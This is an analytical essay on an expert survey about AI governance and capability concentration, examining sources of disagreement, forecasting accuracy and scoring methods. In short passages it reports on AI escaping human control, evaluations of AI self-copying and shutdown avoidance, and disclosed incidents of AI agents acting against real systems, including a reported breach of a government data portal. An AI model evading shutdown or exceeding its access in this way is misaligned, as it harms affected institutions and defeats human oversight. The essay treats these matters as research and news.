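Brandt and Segal's leading explanation is that respondents disagree about whether *scaling laws* will hold. Scaling laws are observed patterns in which models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. If they hold, building the most advanced models will probably require ever larger investments that few can afford. If they break down, the leaders' extra spending will improve their models less, and others may catch up. Brandt and Segal also suggest that respondents understood diffusion differently, and at least three other explanations are possible.

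| Explanation | Pattern that would support it | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Experts disagree about scaling | The split is sharpest among people who know AI well | What is the chance that training a leading model in 2035 will cost more than $100 billion? |
| Respondents read the question differently | People at opposite ends give similar numbers when asked to count | How many countries, and how many companies, will be able to build a frontier model? |
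| Different groups hold different views | Each age group or profession forms a single cluster | Which field do you work in, and where do you get most of your information about AI? |
| The slider draws people to its ends | Scores pile up at exactly 0 and 100 | The same question with a number box, for a random half of respondents |
| Unsure respondents pick the likelier end | Extreme scores often come with low confidence | Divide 100 points among "5 or fewer builders", "6 to 23" and "24 or more" |

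Experts who almost agree can also give very different answers. Two colleagues might both think that 2035 will bring either three builders or forty, with one giving three builders a 55 percent chance and the other 45 percent. If each moves the slider to the outcome they consider more likely, one will answer near 0 and the other near 100. CFR asked how concentrated respondents "expect" capabilities to be, which could mean the most likely outcome or an average of the possibilities.

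There is some evidence for this. Brandt and Segal call the experts "opinionated" because so few chose the middle, but also say the experts expressed a high degree of humility about their forecasts. Both descriptions make sense if many of the extreme scores were tentative. CFR could check this by publishing the confidence ratings separately for experts who chose scores near the ends and those who chose scores near the middle.

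The slider itself is a weak explanation for the two clusters on capability, because the same people used the same kind of slider for governance and their answers formed one cluster. The "whipping" that Brucks and Levav observed may have pushed some capability scores closer to the ends of the scale, but a general pull towards the ends should have split the governance scores into two clusters as well.

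Age explains part of the split, since younger respondents were more likely to expect concentration, but every age group was divided. Guessing "diffused" for every respondent would be right 54 percent of the time, and guessing the majority view in each respondent's age group would be right 62 percent of the time. Profession may not explain much either. In the first LEAP results, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant.

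The remaining explanations are scaling, different readings of the question and hidden uncertainty. CFR could test the scaling explanation with data it already has. Of the respondents who rated their familiarity with AI technology, 27 percent gave themselves 1 or 2 out of 5. Few of them are likely to have firm views on scaling, so if their answers are as sharply divided as those of the other respondents, scaling is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. Until someone makes these comparisons, there is no good reason to prefer Brandt and Segal's leading explanation to the other two.

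### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

Experts can give different answers because they disagree or because each is uncertain. If one doctor is certain that a patient will recover in two weeks and another is certain it will take ten, they disagree. If both think it could take anywhere from two to ten weeks, they agree but are uncertain. A patient who asked each doctor for a single number might hear "two" and "ten" in both cases.

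Percentile forecasts separate the two. Here are invented forecasts of the number of frontier builders in 2035:

| | 25th percentile | 50th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Expert B | 14 | 20 | 26 |

In a bell-shaped distribution, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is about 1.35 standard deviations. Expert A's gap of 6 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 4.4, and expert B's gap of 12 implies about 8.9. The *variance*, which is the standard deviation squared, can be split into two parts:

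- **Uncertainty within each person:** the average of the two variances, (20 + 79) ÷ 2 ≈ 49
- **Disagreement between people:** the variance of the two central forecasts around their mean of 13, (7² + 7²) ÷ 2 = 49

The total variance is about 98, half from differences among the experts' central forecasts and half from each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast. Someone planning for 2035 needs the total, because the central forecasts alone would understate the uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 7 instead of about 10.

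Murphy and colleagues did this calculation with real forecasts by fitting a distribution to each person's percentiles and combining the distributions. Across all the questions that allowed it, forecasters' own uncertainty made up 49 percent of the variance and disagreement between them made up 51 percent. The split depends partly on the shape of the fitted distributions, especially at the extremes, which the percentiles don't cover.

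Disagreement between experts and uncertainty within each expert's forecast can produce almost identical ranges. On the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 9 to 30 percent, which measures disagreement. The typical expert's own 25th and 75th percentile forecasts were 9 and 28 percent, which measure uncertainty. Uncertainty within individual experts' forecasts accounted for 65 percent of the variance for 2025 and 53 percent for 2030. The experts were less sure about the later date, but their disagreement grew faster than their uncertainty.

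CFR's confidence ratings can't support this calculation, because they don't translate into a range of builders. CFR would have to ask experts for percentiles, or have them divide points among several outcomes.

Asking experts to divide points also works only if the organisers keep each person's answers. In the MIT Delphi, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk. MIT FutureTech, a research group, displays the averages as a heatmap. An average of 50 points on "minor" and 50 on "catastrophic" could mean that every expert was torn between the two, or that half were certain of each.

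### IST's question about losing human control

IST asked respondents how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent. They report that answers clustered at both ends, so the median is a poor guide to what a typical respondent thinks.

For a yes-or-no event, a single probability expresses one person's uncertainty. Someone who answers 50 percent is as uncertain as possible, while someone who answers 2 percent is nearly sure the event won't happen. The variance, *p* × (1 − *p*), measures this uncertainty, where *p* is the probability. Two respondents at IST's quartiles, 15 and 75 percent, have an average uncertainty of (0.1275 + 0.1875) ÷ 2, or about 0.16, and the variance between their answers is 0.09. Even with answers 60 points apart,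 nearly two-thirds of the total variation is uncertainty within each person.

Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "losing control." In their comments, several respondents described a gradual loss of oversight, in which people stop understanding what they have handed over to AI and lose the skills to take it back. Others worried about systems that pursue the wrong objectives. A respondent who expects gradual erosion might answer 75 percent, while another who expects the same erosion but defines losing control as having an AI that nobody can shut down might answer 15 percent.

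The experts' answers about catastrophe suggest that many of them took losing control to mean something milder than a disaster. Eighty-seven percent put the chance of losing control at 10 percent or higher, but only 26 percent gave a chance that high to AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. At least six in ten therefore gave a chance of 10 percent or higher to losing control but not to such a catastrophe.

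IST could ask separately about a specific failure, such as a developer being unable to shut down one of its own AI systems for 30 days. If the answers formed a single cluster, the wording of the original question would explain much of the spread in its answers.

### Research on where expert disagreement comes from

Three studies investigate the causes of disagreement about AI. They cover economic growth and catastrophic risk rather than world order, but CFR could use their methods.

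Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked whether economists disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what better AI will do to the economy. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast growth and other outcomes under each scenario. For economists' forecasts of US economic growth in 2030, the variance broke down as follows:

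| Source of variation | Share of total variance |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty within each economist | About 84% |
| Disagreement about growth within a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The raw forecasts help explain why the last figure is so small. An economist at the lower quartile gave rapid progress a 6.7 percent chance, and one at the upper quartile gave it 20 percent. The median growth forecasts were 2.0 percent a year with slow progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid therefore raises expected growth by less than 0.2 points. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a much larger difference.

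The result contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had concluded that the disagreement was about AI and not about economics. But Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. Each scenario combined progress in research, coding, robotics and other areas, so two people thinking about "rapid progress" could have imagined rather different machines. The researchers think the effect is small, because the written explanations suggested that most people understood the scenarios in similar ways.

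CFR could use the same design to test the scaling explanation. It would ask experts how likely scaling laws are to hold until 2035, then how many organisations would be building frontier AI if they do and if they don't. Two experts might agree that scaling will continue but disagree about whether three organisations or thirty could pay for it.

Disagreement about catastrophic risk seems more fundamental. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of work by 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They read background material, debated online and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

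The sceptics and the worried group hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years explained little of it either. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the gap was whether evaluators would detect dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of it.

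The two groups differed far more about the longer term. Both thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, had driven others to extinction.

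The organisers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, and staff at the project's funder helped find the worried participants. Ordinary experts may be easier to persuade. Even so, the study suggests that more evidence or discussion may not settle a disagreement soon.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for patterns in the beliefs of 111 AI researchers, engineers and students. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could simply switch them off and that others exaggerated the risks. Another set of linked beliefs centered on the view that advanced AI would be an agent that could resist control. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. Field interprets this as a gap that better communication could fill.

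This evidence is weaker than the other two studies'. Only 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. Linked beliefs also don't prove that there are two camps. On a five-point scale, the average rating for "future AIs will be tools without their own goals" was 3.06, with a standard deviation of 1.07. If respondents had divided evenly between the two extremes, it would have been about 2. Many were evidently in between, unlike CFR's respondents on capability.

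### Which of the four futures most respondents expect

In CFR's survey, about 80 percent expect fragmented governance and 46 percent expect concentrated capability. These two headline results don't show which of the four futures is the most popular, because the number who expect both depends on how far the two groups overlap.

Eighty percent of respondents expect fragmentation and 46 percent expect concentration. These shares add up to 126 percent, so at least 26 percent of respondents must expect both. At most 46 percent can expect both, because only 46 percent expect concentration. By the same reasoning, between 34 and 54 percent expect fragmentation with diffusion.

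| Future | Smallest overlap between fragmentation and concentration | Answers to the two questions unrelated | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested Hegemony (fragmented, concentrated) | 26% | 37% | 46% |
| Fragmented Multipolarity (fragmented, diffused) | 54% | 43% | 34% |
| Regulated Bipolarity (coherent, concentrated) | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| Inclusive Governance (coherent, diffused) | 0% | 11% | 20% |

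Fragmented Multipolarity leads if the answers are unrelated, but a modest correlation between them could put Contested Hegemony ahead. The two tie at 40 percent each if 87 percent of the experts who expect concentration also expect fragmentation, compared with 74 percent of those who expect diffusion. Any larger gap would make Contested Hegemony the most commonly expected outcome.

Some conclusions hold whatever the overlap. One of the two fragmented futures must be the most popular, with at least 40 percent, and neither coherent future can have more than 20 percent. (CFR's figure for fragmentation is "more than 80 percent", so the true numbers differ slightly.)

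Brandt and Segal show the responses in a scatterplot laid over the four futures, but they don't state in the text how many fall in each. CFR could clear this up by publishing the percentage of responses in each future.

### Agreement needs testing too

The broad agreement on governance is more convincing if respondents reached it independently. They may have drawn the same conclusion from good evidence, such as the separate laws that the EU and China have adopted. But they also read many of the same articles and attend the same briefings, so they may share mistakes.

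Shared mistakes greatly reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* answers is about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 362 respondents and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 10. Nobody knows the real correlation for CFR's survey, but inviting another thousand members of the same network would barely help.

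An organiser can test whether one community is responsible for a result. In LEAP, 14 percent of the experts invited and 28 percent of those who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often work on AI risk. Murphy and colleagues gave respondents with these ties less weight and found no meaningful change in the overall results. CFR could similarly compare its members with respondents from its partner institutes abroad, if enough of them answered.

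A vague question can also make respondents appear to agree. On the governance slider, people who expect quite different worlds can give similar scores. To check whether this happened, CFR could ask respondents to choose among concrete descriptions of 2035. If the 80 percent split among several descriptions, they had agreed mainly on the word "fragmented".

Whether experts appear to agree also depends on how a study defines consensus. For two sets of ratings, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90 percent of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to fall exactly on it. Ojanen and colleagues counted their result on restricting larger models as high consensus, but it would fail that test. Saeri and colleagues didn't apply a threshold to the harm forecasts, because reducing each expert's spread of probabilities to one category would have hidden the uncertainty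 they wanted to measure.

### What Delphi rounds add

A Delphi study can show whether experts still disagree after exchanging reasons. Their answers should converge if they differed only over a definition, but they may well keep disagreeing if they weighed the same evidence differently.

But experts may also move towards the majority simply because it is the majority. Anonymity protects them from pressure by senior colleagues, but a chart of the group's answers can still show them that they are alone in their view. If an outlier who knows something the others don't gives in, the group loses valuable information. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds. Following peers can be sensible, since a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence, but it could also spread a mistake through the whole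 group.

The histograms that Saeri and colleagues showed alongside the written reasons may have encouraged people to move their answers towards the group's. In later rounds, the researchers also pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made it easier to leave them unchanged. Convergence in such a study therefore doesn't show how much the written reasons influenced people.

A randomised second round could help explain the split in the capability scores. CFR could show a third of its respondents a histogram of the scores, another third a selection of written reasons from both clusters, and the rest nothing new. If respondents changed their scores after seeing only the histogram, that would suggest conformity. If those who read the reasons changed theirs much more, CFR could ask them why. Answers such as "I was counting companies" would show that the question had caused part of the split,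 and answers about the cost of training would support the scaling explanation. CFR should publish the first-round scores alongside the revised ones, so that readers can see how much respondents disagreed before they learned what the others thought.

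## Checking the forecasts against events

Experts can discuss their reasoning, agree and still be wrong. Nobody can score CFR's forecasts before 2035, but researchers have scored many earlier forecasts by political specialists and, more recently, forecasts by people who study AI.

### Tetlock's long study of political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that renowned experts on the Soviet Union made confident predictions that contradicted one another, so he decided to check experts' forecasts against events. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 284 experts gave him 82,361 probability estimates over 20 years. They divided ten points among three possible outcomes, as Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*. For economic growth, the three outcomes could be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, and above 3.25 percent.

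Tetlock published the results in 2005. Specialists struggled to forecast events in their own field better than experts from other fields did, or better than a simple rule that assumes events will happen as often as they have in the past. The worst forecasters were those Tetlock calls hedgehogs, who explain most events through one big idea. He and Dan Gardner defend that finding in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011).

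Tetlock rejects the conclusion many readers drew, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The economist Bryan Caplan thought the comparison unfair. In Econlib (2005), he pointed out that Tetlock had left out questions experts would consider dumb, which are the ones they would most often get right. He added in a second post, on Econlib (2007), that the questions were too easy for the chimps because, with only three options, a random guesser can't predict growth of a million percent. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, accepts much of this but thinks simple extrapolation is the better benchmark, and experts did poorly against it.

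CFR also asked about disputed matters, so Tetlock's results are a reason to be cautious about its survey, even if experts in general forecast better than those results suggest. But his main study covered forecasts only one to five years ahead, and CFR's respondents were looking more than nine years ahead.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored a smaller set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. Some were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and others were about changes to national borders. They used the *Brier score*, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

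| Average Brier score (lower is better) | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-specialists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always forecasting the overall frequency of change | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

Specialists were clearly more accurate than non-specialists at forecasting nuclear proliferation, but not at forecasting border changes. For dates further in the future, errors grew 2.5 times as fast in the border forecasts as in the nuclear ones. But the study is small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the nuclear list changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea).

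One plausible reason for the difference is that a weapons programme leaves evidence years before the first test, while a war that few people expected can change a border. If so, the number of frontier AI builders may be easier to forecast than the rules they will follow, because large data centres also take years to build. But AI methods change far faster than bomb designs, and most of CFR's respondents knew more about diplomacy than about AI.

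### The record on AI

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the first results from its 2022 tournament on existential risk, when 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability the two groups had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
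| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four mistakes are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have made all of them. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

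A year later, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own as a LEAP panellist, with events. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
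|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

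Todd was more optimistic than most about both benchmarks, so the typical forecast missed by more. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

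Todd chose which forecasts to include, and a different selection would have made the forecasters look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey about 2025 alone, in which the median forecasts were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their one large error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters can evidently do well on AI over a short period, but small errors in the assumed speed of progress compound over longer ones, and CFR's respondents had to forecast nine years ahead.

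### Whether errors about AI carry over to diplomacy

People who underestimate AI may still judge governments correctly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters who underestimated AI also overestimated green technology. Specialists thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by late 2026, even though they had misjudged the technology.

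Treaties and institutions usually change slowly, so forecasts of no change should usually be accurate. This makes CFR's finding on governance more likely to be right, but weaker evidence of insight. If the major countries still have competing rules in 2035, most of the experts will have been right, but so will anyone who assumed in 2026 that nothing would change. A correct forecast of coherence would be much stronger evidence.

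Some answers to CFR's survey depend on how fast AI improves. Only 5 percent of respondents expect domestic institutions to keep pace, which becomes even harder if AI advances faster than respondents assumed. Faster progress could help or hinder international rules. It makes a serious accident more likely, which most respondents think would push countries towards common rules, but it also gives each government more reason to race.

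In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so accuracy gave no reason to trust either the pessimists or the optimists more. This suggests that CFR can't use a few short-term questions to identify the experts whose views on 2035 are most reliable.

Forecasters of a binding AI treaty also have hardly any past cases to learn from. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes the same difficulty with nuclear war. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one conflict in eighty years, and the circumstances of 1945 were very different from today's. No treaty with inspections of frontier AI exists yet, so nobody has a record of forecasting one correctly.

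### Have the experts changed their minds?

Survey organisers can test how stable expert opinion is before outcomes are known by repeating their questions. The Atlantic Council repeats many of its questions every autumn, always about the following ten years. The figures below come from Aylward and colleagues' report on the Council's 2023 survey and from its *Global Foresight 2025* (2025).

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
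|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will use nuclear weapons | – | more than 60% | 52% | 78% |
| China will try to take Taiwan by force | 70% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Cooperation will grow most on climate | – | 49% | about half | 19% |
| The United States will lead in technological innovation | – | 63% | – | 47% |
| The United States will lead economically | – | 52% | – | 33% |
| Respondents | – | 288 | 357 | 447 |
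| US citizens among them | – | 60% | just under 55% | 52% |

The Taiwan figures show why it helps to look at more than three surveys. Concern appears to rise steadily from 2023 to 2025. When 2022 is included, concern falls by 20 points in the first year and then returns to its starting level. Opinion may really have moved that way, since Russia's difficulties in Ukraine could have made an invasion look less likely for a while. But someone using the 2022 results to plan for 2033 would have seen a quite different forecast a year later, although hardly any of the ten-year period had passed.

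The share expecting no nuclear use rose even more, from 52 to 78 percent. Aylward and colleagues suggest that respondents became less worried about particular countries and groups. The share expecting Russia to use a nuclear weapon fell from 26 to 15 percent, and the share naming North Korea from 24 to 10 percent. Only the share naming the United States rose noticeably, from 5 to 8 percent.

The share of US citizens fell by about 3 percentage points, so nationality could explain only about 3 points of this change, even if every American had given one answer and everyone else the other. New respondents could explain more. If all 357 people from 2024 had returned with the same opinions, and all 90 extra respondents had expected no nuclear use, the figure would have reached 62 percent. The remaining 16 points would require changes of mind, a changed question or a lot of turnover among respondents.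 The Council doesn't report how many people take part twice.

Changing a question can have a large effect on the answers. Between 2022 and 2023, the share expecting a terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon rose from 3 to 20 percent. In 2022 the only option covering terrorist groups was "other state or a non-state actor", but in 2023 the Council listed them by name, and it acknowledges that this may account for some of the rise. Aylward and colleagues mention no such change for 2025. Still, a drop for nearly every actor at once could result if respondents first had to say whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon, so the two questionnaires need comparing before the drop is treated as a change of mind.

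Nearly all of the fall in climate's share from 49 to 19 percent happened between the 2024 and 2025 surveys. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency in that period, which may have lowered expectations for climate diplomacy. Most of the lost share did not go to AI. Technology governance rose only from about 14 to 20 percent over the two years, and nuclear non-proliferation from 3 to 4 percent, so more than 20 points must have gone to other answers. It would be worth checking whether the list of options had changed.

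Even when experts really do change their minds, their new forecasts can be less accurate. In 2023 a narrow majority of the Council's respondents expected the United States to be the leading economy in ten years, but by 2025 a majority expected it to be China. Lipsky and Yin, the Council economists, think the respondents are probably wrong and point out that professional forecasts have moved the other way. Before the pandemic, Bloomberg Economics expected China to overtake the United States by the early 2030s, but in 2023 it moved the date to the mid-2040s. In 2024 the US economy was still $10 trillion larger than China's.

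(Respondents could defend themselves by saying that "economic power" means more than nominal GDP. China already manufactures and exports more than the United States does. If the Council named the measure in its question, the two sides would at least be arguing about the same thing.)

### What has happened since the CFR survey closed

CFR stopped collecting answers on 16 June 2026. Four later developments are relevant to its questions, but none can show whether a forecast for 2035 is correct.

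**AI agent incidents.** From July onwards, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had acted against real systems. OpenAI had published 19 by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). More than 70 percent of respondents to CFR's survey thought a serious accident with international repercussions would make governance more coherent. The Medicare breach was international, since an American company's agent entered an Australian government system, but it is unclear whether it was serious enough to count. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor, and CFR never defined "serious". Even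 if the case counts, new rules could take years to follow, and governments could later abandon them.

In September the US and Chinese governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The announcement is relevant to the governance slider and to the common view that a US-China agreement would drive any binding framework. But a dialogue creates no shared rules, and either government can end it.

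Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement included this. The talks are relevant to CFR's questions about a treaty and about military escalation. However, an unwritten promise doesn't provide for inspections, and both countries will probably have new leaders before 2035.

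**Shorter timelines.** Also in November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is relevant to the capability slider and to whether institutions will keep pace, but it is another forecast rather than an event, and it doesn't show how many companies or countries would have such a system eight years later.

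Early signs like these should still shift a forecast a little. Suppose an expert gave a binding AI treaty a 5 percent chance. She thinks that if there is going to be a treaty, there is a 90 percent chance of an early US-China dialogue, but that even without a treaty the chance of a dialogue is 50 percent. After the September announcement, her forecast should be:

(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.50) ≈ 9 percent

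Her estimate nearly doubles, yet she still expects no treaty. The dialogue is weak evidence because great powers often start talks that lead nowhere.

### Which of CFR's questions anyone can score

Forecasters sometimes apply a *clairvoyance test* to their questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the words mean. Few old forecasts pass this test. *How feasible is long-range forecasting* quotes a reviewer of past attempts who found that many were too vague to judge and that forecasters had rarely stated their confidence as a number. Open Philanthropy adds that governments may stop collecting the data a forecast relied on.

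CFR's treaty question comes closest to being checkable against events, because in 2035 anyone will be able to read the treaties in force. The question about the frontier landscape, with options such as a US-China duopoly, could also be checked if CFR said how far behind the leader a country may be and still count as a near-peer. The question about who drove a binding framework can be scored only if such a framework exists, and even then historians might disagree about who drove it.

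Most of the other questions can't be checked against events, because they concern causes, comparisons between imaginary worlds or things nobody measures. CFR could track something observable in the meantime for all but one of the questions below.

| CFR question | Why no one can score it cleanly | Interim indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Governance slider | The middle of the scale has no definition | Whether the United States, China and the EU accept one another's safety tests |
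| Capability slider | "Actors" could be countries or companies | Number of each with a model within six months of the best, counted every December |
| Who sets standards | The question covers safety, fairness, transparency and more | Number of leading models that developers release unchanged in the United States, the EU and China |
| Domestic institutions | "Keeping pace" has no measure | Months between a serious AI incident and a regulator's first formal action |
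| Leverage of non-state actors | It combines economic, political and military power | How often governments block or delay a leading lab's release |
| Distribution of productivity gains | The answer options overlap | Productivity growth in rich and poor countries |
| Military AI and great-power conflict | Nobody can observe the same decade without military AI | Whether Washington and Beijing use their incident channel in a crisis |
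| Ranking of the four futures | At most one of them will happen | None that compares all four |

CFR should choose and publish its indicators in advance so that it can't pick the ones that happen to support the experts. Each indicator is also only a partial substitute for the outcome it is meant to measure. For example, a regulator can act within a week and still make a poor decision.

The seven conditional questions can be tested differently, because respondents predicted how an event would shift their own estimates. If the event happens, CFR can ask them the slider questions again. It could do this with the agent incidents by asking the same people whether they consider any of the incidents serious, then comparing the change in their governance scores with the change they predicted. If the scores of those who answer yes hardly change, the finding that more than 70 percent expect an accident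 to bring coherence will look much weaker.

AI systems could cheaply update forecasts for the interim indicators. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament in which ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant. CFR could have such systems forecast each indicator every month and ask its experts only once a year. It is less certain that the systems could handle conditional questions, which Alexander lists among the remaining challenges.

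### Scoring a forecast about a treaty

Suppose an expert gives the treaty CFR describes a 10 percent chance of being in force by the end of 2035. Her Brier score will be:

- **If there is no treaty:** (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01
- **If there is a treaty:** (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

A forecaster can't improve her expected score by exaggerating. Lower scores are better, and if she believes the probability is 10 percent and says so, she expects a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. Answering zero would raise the expected score to 0.10, and answering 40 percent would raise it to 0.18.

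CFR can't calculate any of this from its own data, because respondents chose from a scale of "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". If "Unlikely" means 10 percent to one expert and 40 percent to another, their scores would be 0.01 and 0.16 if there is no treaty. CFR could still fix this by asking the respondents it can identify for a numerical probability, ideally before much more happens.

One treaty question would show little about anyone's forecasting skill. If the true chance is 10 percent, then one time in ten someone who says 40 percent will score better than someone who says 10 percent. All the respondents would also be scored on the same outcome, so a surprise would give nearly all of them poor scores. To judge the experts fairly, CFR needs dozens of questions on different subjects, and the interim indicators could supply many of them.

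Brier scores are also a poor test of forecasts about very rare disasters. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and one of 0.01 percent scores almost 0, although the first forecast was a hundred times higher. *The Probability Conflation*, a reply to Tetlock and others, argues more broadly that forecasting tournaments are incompatible with the methods statisticians use for extreme risks.

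Adding an earlier deadline would also let CFR check the experts' reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues explain that people often underestimate how quickly a small yearly chance adds up. An expert who thinks a treaty has a steady 2 percent chance of taking effect each year should give it about 4 percent over two years. For the nine years from 2027 to 2035, she should give it:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁹ ≈ 17 percent

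If a respondent gives an event a 4 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028 and a 5 percent chance by the end of 2035, she may have a good reason, such as a belief that governments will act soon or not at all. But she may have had only a vague sense that the event was "unlikely" by either date. The survey software could show her a follow-up question to find out which explanation is right.
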